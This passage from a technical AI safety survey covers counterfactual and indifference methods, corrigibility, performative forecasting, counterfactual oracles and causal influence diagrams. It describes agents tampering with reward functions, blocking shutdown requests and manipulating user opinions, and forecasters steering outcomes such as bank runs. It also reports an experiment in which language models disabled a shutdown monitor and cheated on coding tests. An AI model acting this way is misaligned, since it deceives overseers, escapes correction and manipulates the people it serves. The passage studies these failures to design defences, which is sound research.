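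In the chess game, suppose the default is to leave the rewards alone. If the coin lands heads, the agent's goal is R_white even if it has swapped the rewards, so it gains nothing by throwing the game. For the child with independent parents, suppose the default is to ask the mother. The father's answer then leaves the child's credence in R_B at 1/2, because it carries no information about what the mother would have said. If the default is to ask people plainly, rewiring a person who leans to v doesn't change the fact that she would have answered "v". Defining the goal this way removes the agent's influence in every possible world, so it doesn't rely on changes that cancel on average.

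The construction allows any default policy, however bad. If the default is to build the reversing robot and then ask, the resulting process is just as uninfluenceable, and the agent will pursue the opposite of what each person originally wanted.

### The robot that gives everyone a wristband

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply counterfactuals to a robot at a concert venue. Half of the customers are adults and half are too young to drink. At the entrance, the robot sees whether a customer looks adult, and appearances are accurate two times in three. It can hand over an "18 and over" wristband, withhold one, or check the customer's ID. Checking ID always leads to the right decision but reduces the robot's reward by 1. If the robot doesn't check, there is a 1 percent chance that a human will, and the human then corrects any mistake and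 deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. Later, the same robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 for serving somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without one.

Each job's rewards are sensible on their own. With only the entrance rewards, the robot gives wristbands to customers who look adult, and with only the bar rewards, it serves customers who have wristbands. When it does both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so it can sell them drinks later.

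If the robot judges age by looks, half of the customers get wristbands and it pays a fine with probability 1/3 × 1/100. Its expected reward is 1/2 − 1/300, or about 0.497. If it gives everyone a wristband, a human catches it with probability 1/2 × 1/100, and it then pays the fine and loses the sale. Its expected reward rises to 199/200 − 1/200 = 0.99, and the share of under-age customers it serves rises from 33 percent to 99 percent.

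The policy counterfactual replaces the event "this customer has a wristband" with "this customer would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID". An adult would have one and a minor wouldn't, so the probability of this event is the robot's credence that the customer is an adult. An extra wristband doesn't change a customer's age, so the robot goes back to judging by looks. Always checking ID is a poor policy that scores −1 by the original rewards, but the robot uses it only to define the goal and doesn't have to follow it.

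This version takes some control away from the staff. Suppose a manager removes the wristband of an adult who is already drunk. The robot will still serve him, because he would have had a wristband if the robot had checked his ID. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the policy counterfactual isn't useful when people need the real event to control the agent.

Their causal counterfactual still uses the real wristband. The robot earns 1 for serving a customer whom a human has checked and found to be an adult, loses 1 for serving one whom a human has found to be under age, and gets 0 for any other drink. At the entrance, the robot does not affect whom a human checks, and the human will correct the wristband anyway, so extra wristbands only bring fines.

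At the bar, a wristband shows that either no human checked this customer or a human found the customer to be an adult. If the customer also looks adult and the robot has paid no fine, the chance that a human confirmed the customer's age is 2/299. Serving the drink therefore has a slightly positive expected payoff and no risk of a loss. If the customer has no wristband, serving can only lead to a loss. The robot therefore serves every customer with a wristband and no one else, although almost all of the drinks it pours earn it nothing.

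| What the bar reward depends on | Wristbands for those who look adult | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The real wristband | 0.497 | 0.990 |
| The wristband after an imagined ID check (policy counterfactual) | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| The result of a real human check (causal counterfactual) | 0.0017 | 0 |

The two repairs produce the same behaviour here, but for different reasons. Suppose checking ID cost the robot 0.1 instead of 1. Under the policy counterfactual, it would check everybody, since knowing who is an adult lets it earn more at the bar. Under the causal counterfactual, it would still judge age by looks, because checking would save it only an expected fine of 1/300.

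### What the causal counterfactual requires

The policy counterfactual requires a suitable default policy and a model of what it would lead to. The causal counterfactual requires two stand-in events, one for the real event happening and one for it not happening. Armstrong and O'Rourke set these conditions:

- The agent can't change the expected probability of either stand-in.
- A stand-in is never more probable than the lowest probability to which the agent could bring the real event it represents.
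- At least one stand-in always remains possible.
- Each stand-in is independent of the reward attached to it.

Under these conditions, people provably keep control through the real event. Once it is certain whether that event happened, the stand-in for the other outcome has probability zero, so the agent maximises the reward that matches what happened.

Each condition can fail in ordinary situations. If the robot can steer the human inspector towards particular customers, it can change the probability of a stand-in. If the robot sees the inspector go home, neither stand-in is possible any longer, and the robot has no reason to serve or refuse anyone.

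The independence condition is the hardest to meet. Taylor's hidden die for the off switch is a similar device. The bad bets and the manipulation in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* both arise because payoffs in the rare cases differ from those in ordinary cases, and an agent that counts only the rare cases prepares for them and neglects the rest.

If the condition means ordinary statistical independence, it fails even in the wristband example, because the robot serves every adult whom a human has checked but only half of all customers. The totals in the table still hold without the condition, because a human who checks a customer corrects the wristband whatever the robot did before.

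### Three agents that learn the wrong thing

Armstrong and colleagues tested the default-policy construction on the example of the child who asks for career advice, using a grid of 4 by 3 squares. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. Some money directly north of the start is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and a stethoscope directly south is worth 1 under the doctor's. Each turn reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent reaches tells it which reward function is correct. Until then, the agent gives each function half weight.

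The standard agent learns this way. The counterfactual agent has a default policy of walking east to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. Armstrong and colleagues trained both agents by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each setup, and treated the mother's answer as correct.

| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent, by its own count | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
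|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They always agree, either way equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setup, both agents end up with the money. The counterfactual agent already knows what the mother would say and takes one step north. The standard agent also knows, but the banker's reward function gets full weight only after she has said it, so the agent walks to her and back, which takes five turns instead of one.

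In the second case, the standard agent avoids both parents because either would tell it to be a doctor, which brings little reward. Until it asks, the money still counts for half of 10, so it goes north and calculates its reward as 4.9. But the agent knew what answer it would get, and judged by that answer it has earned nothing and used up a turn.

The learning process in the third setup is unriggable but influenceable. The standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and expects an average score of (9.7 + 0.7)/2 = 5.2. But when the parents disagree, which happens half the time, it collects the wrong object and scores −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0.

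This comparison measures performance by the counterfactual agent's own goal, which affects some of the results more than others. The needless walk to the mother lowers the score by 0.4 under either reward function. Refusing to ask is also a failure whichever parent is right, since both would have said "doctor". But the third result depends entirely on the mother being the authority. If the father were, the standard agent would score 5.2 and the counterfactual agent would score 2.25. The experiment shows that the construction makes an agent pursue the goal its default policy picks out, but not whether the designers picked the right parent.

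The agents also started with correct probabilities for the parents' answers, and simple arithmetic gives the same scores as the runs. So the runs confirm that a basic learning algorithm finds these policies, but they don't test whether an agent could learn for itself what would have happened under the default.

### Choosing the default

The most obvious default is for the agent to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues examine an objective based on this default, which evaluates each moment by the preferences the person would have had by then if the agent had never acted. Unlike a goal fixed at the start, it allows for people changing their minds on their own. But it gives no weight to improvements that only the agent could bring about, such as a student coming to enjoy mathematics through a good AI tutor.

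This objective can also reward harmful influence. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy, and left alone he never pursues it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it and rate each further step at −10. The objective judges the assistant by the preferences of the Derek who was left alone, which the assistant can't change. That Derek still has the ambition, so his preferences favour pushing the real Derek into poetry and keeping him there.

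Doing nothing may also be uninformative. If nobody had turned the agent on, people might have had no reason to put anything in the envelope. A default of only asking questions would produce more information, and because the agent only imagines following it, even very intrusive questions would bother nobody. The agent's goal would then be whatever people would have said under that questioning, so the designer again has to decide which questions are fair.

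### Modelling a world that never happens

Since the agent doesn't follow the default policy, it has to infer what that policy would have led to. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* works through a case where this is possible. An agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent visits a square where the user corrects the function to favour diamonds. The agent can also step on other squares that change the reward function directly. An ordinary learning agent uses those squares to make both objects valuable and collects everything.

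A counterfactual agent in the same grid has the default policy of going to the user and staying there. Once it has explored and learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that the default would have led to a reward function for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Unlike Bayesian preference learning, this doesn't require the designer to specify how the user's behaviour relates to what she wants. But the agent can make the prediction only if the mechanism behind the user's corrections is learnable and works the same way in the real and imagined worlds. The prediction can also take a lot of computation.

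Both requirements are easy to meet in a grid, where the user always makes the same correction. They are harder to meet with people who have lived alongside an AI system for a year, because the imagined versions of those people spent that year without it.

Even a model that predicts every observation correctly may not determine what would have happened without the agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that their definition depends on the model of the world. Suppose the mother in the gridworld is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". A designer could model her answer as already fixed but hidden, or as decided at random when the child asks. Both models predict the same observations. Under the first, asking her reveals the child's goal. Under the second, the environment contains no fact about what she would have said, so each reward function keeps probability 1/2 under the formula even after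 she answers. The agent would then skip the visit and take the money, for a score of 4.9.

### Correcting the agent while it runs

People often discover what they want from an AI system by seeing it do something they don't want. Suppose a household robot tidies its owner's desk and throws away papers she needed. If she notices, she will tell it to leave her papers alone. The probability that she notices is 0.9 if the robot works in front of her and 0.1 if it works while she is out. The robot can therefore change its expected reward function by choosing when to tidy, which makes its learning process riggable. Armstrong and colleagues expect this of almost any learning process that people can correct at run time.

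To make the process unriggable, the designer would have to make the owner's correction equally likely whatever the robot does, so the owner could no longer correct the robot in response to its behaviour. The owner could still change their mind for reasons unrelated to the robot, but that wouldn't help them catch its mistakes.

A counterfactual goal protects the robot's learning by giving up these corrections. If the robot had done nothing, no papers would have gone missing and the owner would not have complained. Her real complaint therefore matters only as evidence of what she would have said if no papers had gone missing. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this drawback, noting that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update if people would not have made it under the default policy.

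One remedy in that paper is to let users replace the learning process. The agent pursues a counterfactual goal but plans as if its present learning process will stay in place, so it gains nothing by preventing a replacement. If the learning goes wrong, the users can substitute a process that always returns the reward function they have currently set.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) applies a similar idea to a stop button. The agent plans in an imagined world where pressing the button doesn't affect what it can do next, then carries out that plan in the real world, where the button works. It may predict a press, but it has no direct incentive to use resources to prevent one. It also has no reason to prepare for one, such as by putting down a heavy load in time.

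*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) applies the counterfactual to the agent's response to a goal update instead of to the goal itself. The agent can refuse any update without penalty, and each of its actions includes the choice to accept or refuse. Its reward for an action is the value its original goal would give to taking that action and refusing updates, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them. The agent chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, but that reward already includes the value of long-term consequences.

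Suppose an agent gets 10 for reaching a target. If it takes the direct route, there is a 0.5 chance that people will ask it to shut down, leaving it with nothing. It can first take a detour to disable these requests, which reduces its payoff by 1. With a bonus of 0.1, the transformation changes its payoffs as follows.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
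| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable requests first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, forbidding refusal would only make the agent take the detour, since 9 is more than 5. The agent with the transformed goal goes directly to the target and lets people shut it down on the way. Hudson proves that, under stated conditions, the transformed goal gives the agent no reason to avoid updates and does not reduce its performance as long as nobody requests one.

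Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. The models disabled the monitor 73 percent of the time when the goal was simply to pass the tests, and 1 percent of the time when they were given the transformed goal. With the transformed goal they still cheated in about 92 percent of cases, and the monitor caught nearly all of it. The result shows that the models can act on the transformed goal when told to, but not that training would instil it.

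Hudson's agent accepts corrections but doesn't try to anticipate them. The household robot would keep throwing away papers until its owner objected, whereas an agent uncertain about a counterfactual goal might hold back. Hudson acknowledges that an agent can do serious damage before anyone requests an update, and that it may block a shutdown as a side effect. If the agent would lose nothing by preventing updates, the transformation also gives it no reason to avoid doing so. The designers must therefore make sure that disrupting the update channel always involves some loss for the agent.

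## Can a calibrated forecaster still steer what it forecasts?

The agents discussed so far each had a goal and some way of acting on it. In AI safety research, an oracle is a system that only answers questions and leaves the acting to people. Its answers are its only means of influence, and designers can reward it for accuracy alone. But people respond to forecasts, so an oracle can also become more accurate by changing what happens.

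### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability v happen a fraction v of the time, for every v that it announces:

P(Y = 1 | forecast = v) = v

Here Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats calibration as a test that any probabilistic forecast must pass. The test is also easy to pass. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is calibrated.

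Designers therefore also use a scoring rule, which grades each forecast after the event. A rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the probabilities the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Squared error is strictly proper. When an event has probability q and the forecaster announces p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

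The first term is the penalty for announcing something other than q. The second measures how unpredictable the event is. If q is fixed, the forecaster can only reduce the first term, so it announces q. This reasoning assumes that nobody involved can influence the predicted event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption openly in 1956.

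### A forecast that starts a bank run

Suppose depositors read a forecast of whether their bank will suffer a run. A run happens with probability 0.1 if the announced probability is below 0.5, and with probability 0.98 otherwise. A forecaster is calibrated whether it announces 0.1 for 1,000 such banks and sees about 100 runs, or announces 0.98 and sees about 980.

The expected squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the first announcement and 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 for the second. A forecaster that picks its announcements to minimise error therefore chooses the second and causes the runs. It does so because a nearly certain event is easier to forecast than one with a one-in-ten chance, not because it gains anything from a bank's collapse itself. If every bank that would fail after the calm forecast would also fail after the alarming one, the choice of forecast determines the outcome for 880 banks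 in 1,000.

Calibration constrains a forecaster even less than unriggability constrains a learner. Unriggability fixes the average of what the agent learns, while calibration fixes only the average gap between forecasts and outcomes. A forecaster can therefore change the outcomes and stay calibrated, as long as its forecasts change with them.

People adapt to forecasts that have little basis. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants faced the same choice in five rounds, and after each round they saw an AI's prediction and the outcome. Their behaviour shifted with how the AI made its predictions, which made initially arbitrary predictions more accurate.

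It is less clear that a trained forecaster would exploit this, since ordinary training on historical data never rewards it for changing an outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists ways it still could. A model might search over possible predictions and compare their expected scores. It might learn from historical data to seek a good score, then be deployed where its forecasts affect outcomes. Developers might also use a training method that isn't gradient-based.

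### Fixed points and retraining

Let f(p) be the probability of the event after the forecaster announces p. An announcement is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people react to it. The bank has two fixed points, at 0.1 and 0.98.

Perdomo recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that correct public forecasts can exist. If f is continuous, at least one such forecast always exists.

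Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and they distinguish two properties a designer might want in a model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that result from using it. A performatively stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.

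Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5)

A forecaster that ignores its own influence announces 0.70. Heads then comes up 74 percent of the time, so it retrains and announces 0.74, then 0.748, and approaches the stable forecast of 0.75. The forecast with the lowest total error is about 0.83, although heads then comes up only 77 percent of the time. This forecast overstates the chance of heads slightly but makes the coin more predictable, so the total error is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 at the stable forecast.

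Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't react too strongly to the model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reviews later results. A stable model may not exist when people act on a threshold, as the depositors do, and finding one can be computationally intractable when the data react strongly. But a broad class of online learning methods reaches approximate stability, on average over the models deployed, no matter how the data react.

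Retraining can settle on a different forecast from the one that minimises error. If a forecaster first announces a 0.2 probability of a bank run, runs occur 10 percent of the time, so it moves to 0.1 and stays there, even though announcing 0.98 would give a lower error. If it starts at 0.6, it moves to 0.98. The starting forecast therefore determines whether a run is unlikely or almost certain, and retraining does not favour the more predictable outcome.

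A stable model can be less accurate than an unstable one. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together under suitable conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can also be the worst one. Suppose that announcing a probability p makes the event occur with probability f(p) = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5). Retraining converges to 0.5, where the expected squared error is 0.25, higher than for any other announcement. Announcing 1 raises the event's probability to 0.9 and cuts the error to 0.10. Announcing 0 lowers the probability to 0.1 and gives the same error.

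### When honest scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

Squared error can reward exaggeration, and other strictly proper scoring rules have a similar problem. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that for every such rule, there are cases with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes depend on forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

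In one bank-run example, the chance of a run varies smoothly with the announced probability, and the two are equal at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The announcement that minimizes expected squared error is 1, which makes the chance of a run about 0.95. The expected error is then about 0.05, compared with 0.09 for announcing 0.1 or 0.9. The forecaster therefore makes a run likely and also overstates its probability. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

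For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule tailored to a known limit on the forecaster's influence can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired. However, such a rule penalizes errors very unevenly, so an error near 2/3 might matter exponentially more than the same error near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth.

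Even where the repair works, the forecaster can still choose between fixed points, and it will prefer the highest or the lowest depending on the scoring rule. A designer could pick a rule that favours a forecast of 0.1 over 0.98 for the bank, but would have to know beforehand that a run is the bad outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

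*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes another remedy, zero-sum competition between forecasters. Each forecaster's reward is its score minus its rival's, so neither gains from making an event more predictable, because that raises both scores equally. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes asking for a separate forecast for each response people might make. If the forecast affects the bank only through a regulator's decision to guarantee deposits, the probability of the outcome given a guarantee does not depend on what the forecaster announces. But if the regulator chooses a response by comparing the forecasts, the forecaster can misreport some of them to steer that choice.

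A forecast can also make itself wrong. Suppose the regulator rescues the bank whenever the announced probability of a run is 0.5 or more, and the chance of a run is 0.1 with a rescue and 0.9 without one. No single announcement is correct. But if the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between announcing 0.499 and 0.5, runs happen half of the time, and anyone who rounds its forecasts to the nearest percent will find it calibrated. Perdomo proves that a randomised forecaster of this kind always exists, however people respond, and that algorithms can find it efficiently. In this example, the forecaster's private coin toss determines whether the chance of a run is 0.9 or 0.1.

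Perdomo also explains that such influence is hard to detect because the outcomes look just as they would if the forecaster had predicted them without influencing them. He proves that forecasts can pass every calibration test of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes and having the highest possible error.

### Making an agent act as if an event were impossible

Scoring rules leave the forecaster's influence in its calculation. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle takes it out, using a technique called effective disbelief. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe it in their paper on indifference methods. To make an agent act as if an event Z could never happen, the designer gives it the same constant reward c whenever Z does happen. The value of a policy π is then

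V(π) = c × P(Z) + P(not-Z) × V(π | not-Z)

If the agent can't change the probability of Z, only the last factor depends on its policy, so it chooses as if Z were impossible. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins 1 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads. An ordinary agent declines, but an agent whose reward on heads is constant accepts, because the loss doesn't change its reward. It still believes that the coin may land heads, but has no reason to plan for it.

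The technique fails if the agent can influence Z. An agent that expects less than c from its ordinary reward will then try to make Z happen.

### The oracle that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply this to forecasts. With some small probability, an event E, called an erasure, hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is

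R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle therefore acts as if nobody will ever read it. Its best answer is E[F | E], the expected value of F when the answer stays hidden, which no choice of words can affect.

Suppose that without any announcement, the bank has a 0.1 chance of a run.

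| Announcement | Chance of a run if people read it | Expected error if people read it | Expected error if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

An ordinary error-minimiser uses the third column and announces 0.98, while the counterfactual oracle uses the fourth and announces 0.1. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle's abilities, including that some message would persuade people to release it. The oracle gains nothing by sending that message, because it gets no further reward once people can read it.

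Like a policy counterfactual, this design defines the target as what would happen without the system's influence. Erasures occasionally create those conditions, so the designer doesn't have to model them. A random erasure works as an intervention that hides the answer. If erasures happened more often in calm markets, E[F | E] would be skewed toward outcomes in calm markets.

The design needs a lot of data because the oracle learns only from erased answers. At one erasure per hundred questions, 10,000 training examples require a million questions. More frequent erasures speed up learning but leave people with fewer answers. The automatic system must also determine the truth without human judgement. To learn whether a medical treatment works, people would have to commit to testing it even when they never see the oracle's answer. They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question after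 an erasure, because the first might then predict a world shaped by the second's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world where the system plans. This avoids withholding real answers, but the system needs a good model of what people would do without an answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit becomes 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, but not on the ones people read. If a company would have made 6 with no published forecast, the network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. To be correct after publication, the forecast would have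 to be 10.5.

So the counterfactual oracle gives up calibration on the answers people use so that it has no motive to steer. This works well for warnings, which people want to make false by acting on them. But the answers still have effects. If rumours had already raised the bank's chance of a run to 0.6, the oracle would announce 0.6, and depositors reacting to the announcement would raise the chance to 0.98. The oracle has no reason to start or avoid this run, because effective disbelief also removes any concern about what happens after people read the answer.

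### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and others propose a more ambitious predictor called Scientist AI. They argue that an AI system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and few ways to affect the world beyond its answers. They define a system as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal.

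The bank-run forecaster is a difficult case for this definition. Squared error treats "run" and "no run" symmetrically, so it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either outcome in itself. The forecaster causes the run because, of its two calibrated forecasts, the one that leads to a run is closer to certainty. Removing a forecaster's preferences between outcomes therefore doesn't stop it from steering if it still prefers predictable outcomes.

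*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this through training. Its Predictor learns to approximate the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed set of data. Training must never reward or select a version of the Predictor for the consequences of using its answers. Developers may not choose between saved versions by comparing their errors after deployment, so the difference between 0.09 and 0.02 at the bank never becomes a training signal. *AI Safety* (2026), which describes the design from outside, concludes that this removes incentives for the Predictor to manipulate people or seek influence.

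The Predictor still has to forecast events that its answers affect. Bengio and colleagues treat releasing an answer as an intervention. For each possible announcement q, the Predictor estimates what would happen if the system released q, and a self-consistent announcement satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(announcement = q))

where Q is the Predictor's probability for event y in context x. For the bank, the Predictor reports that both 0.1 and 0.98 are consistent. It doesn't choose between them. That job falls to the scaffold, ordinary code around the Predictor, which must use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lower predicted probability of harm. If no announcement is consistent, the scaffold can pick one that comes as close as possible. With the regulator who rescues the bank at 0.5, even the closest is wrong by about 0.4.

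A guardrail also compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of staying silent. If silence leaves a 0.1 chance of a run, releasing a forecast of 0.98 multiplies the odds of a run by 441, and the guardrail would withhold it at any sensible threshold. This comparison assumes silence is the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis.

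This is a better answer to self-fulfilling forecasts than a scoring rule, because somebody has to choose which forecast comes true, and this approach makes that choice explicit and lets people inspect it. The system as a whole still steers the depositors, now by a criterion its designers wrote. The designers have to decide what counts as harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult question and leave unresolved.

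Their argument that the Predictor itself won't steer is less secure. Consequence-invariance, their formal version of neutrality, requires training to treat futures alike if the prior doesn't distinguish between them. In their example, a number moves left or right at random and forecasts can influence its direction. A predictor with this symmetry can't push the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally towards −5. But it can push the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. A preference for predictability might survive in the same way, since it favours making a run certain and ruling one out equally. Preventing steering therefore depends mostly on the ban on using deployment results in training.

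Bengio and colleagues also prove that the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two quantities. One is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and the other is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards the coordination. They can't directly compute either quantity and haven't yet specified a complete algorithm for preparing the training data. The argument is also meant only for harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. A single announcement can start a bank run, so protection against bank runs depends mainly on the guardrail correctly estimating how depositors will react.

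## How do causal influence diagrams show what an agent has reason to control?

The forecaster that causes a bank run gains accuracy through one causal path, from its announcement to the depositors to the run. Designers can look for such paths before they build a system by drawing a causal influence diagram, which is a directed graph of a decision problem.

Influence diagrams began as an aid for people making decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a system will do if training makes it good at pursuing its objective. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering, deception and manipulation among the problems researchers have since modelled this way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies the same diagrams to the problem of getting an AI system to report what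 it knows.

### The diagram and the model behind it

Take a recommender system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want it to suit the posts to her interests, but not to change her opinions so that she clicks more. The diagram of this problem has three types of node:

- A decision node, usually a square, is something the agent chooses. Here it is the posts to show.
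- A utility node, usually a diamond, is something the agent tries to maximise. Here it is the number of clicks.
- A chance node, usually a circle, is anything else that matters. Here there are three: the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the influenced opinions she has after seeing the posts.

An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. The posts have an arrow to the influenced opinions, and both have arrows to the clicks. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The recommender has an information link from its model of the user's opinions but none from the opinions themselves, so it can tailor its posts only to what the model captures.

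The diagram shows which variables may depend on which, but not how. A structural causal influence model supplies the rest. It gives each node an exogenous variable, which stands for everything outside the diagram that affects that node, such as the user's mood. It also gives each node except the decision a structural function, which computes the node's value from its exogenous variable and from the nodes with arrows into it. For posts D, influenced opinions O and clicks U, the functions are

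O = f_O(D, ε_O)

U = f_U(D, O, ε_U)

The decision has no function until the agent supplies one by choosing a policy. A probability distribution over the exogenous variables completes the model. These variables are independent of one another and contain all the model's randomness. Anyone with the model can therefore compute counterfactuals about the decision.

### Measuring the incentive

Posts may get clicks because they appeal to the user's existing opinions or because they change her opinions. To separate these effects, we use O_d to denote the opinions she would have if the agent chose posts d. U(O_d) then denotes the clicks that the agent's actual posts would get if she had those opinions. U(O_d) is a nested counterfactual because it depends on O_d, which is itself a counterfactual.

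In a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain control incentives intuitively by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through the user's opinions, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the agent's utility, the agent has an incentive to control the user's opinions.

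Carey and colleagues state this precisely. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation s that it might face and some alternative decision d for which

E[U(X_d) | s] ≠ E[U | s]

Here s is everything the agent observes before it decides. The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from acting optimally. The left-hand side is the utility it would expect from the same action if X took the value it would have had under d. Carey and colleagues call this a "control incentive", and Everitt and colleagues add "instrumental" because controlling X is a means of gaining utility.

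Holtman's example of a recommender that suggests five posts in turn puts numbers on the definition. The user leaves the site the first time she doesn't click. She clicks each cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks the first panda post with probability 0.4, but doing so makes her so keen on pandas that she is certain to click the later ones. The expected numbers of clicks are

Cats: 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

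Pandas: 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.0

If her opinions stayed as they were, she would click each panda post with probability 0.4, for a total of about 0.66. Assuming that an enthusiasm for pandas doesn't change her interest in cats, there are four cases:

| Posts shown | Opinions as they would be after cat posts | Opinions as they would be after panda posts |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
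| Pandas | 0.66 | 2.0 |

An agent that maximises clicks shows pandas. If it still showed pandas but the user's opinions were what they would have been after seeing cat posts, its expected clicks would drop from 2.0 to 0.66, so it has an instrumental control incentive over her opinions. The table also shows why the agent chooses pandas, which get 1.03 more expected clicks than cats in total. They get 0.31 fewer on the user's existing tastes, but the change in her opinions adds 1.34.

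Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Developers could train this model on posts that users saw one at a time. It would then learn a click probability of 0.5 for cats and 0.4 for pandas, and the agent would compare 0.97 with 0.66 and show cats. The platform gets less than half as many clicks, because it gives up those that came from the change in her opinions. Path-specific objectives, which count only the effects along chosen paths, generalise this method.

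The redesign leaves the arrow from posts to opinions in place. If the user clicked the first panda post with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, the redesigned agent would choose panda posts based only on her original tastes, and she would still become a panda enthusiast.

### What a path proves

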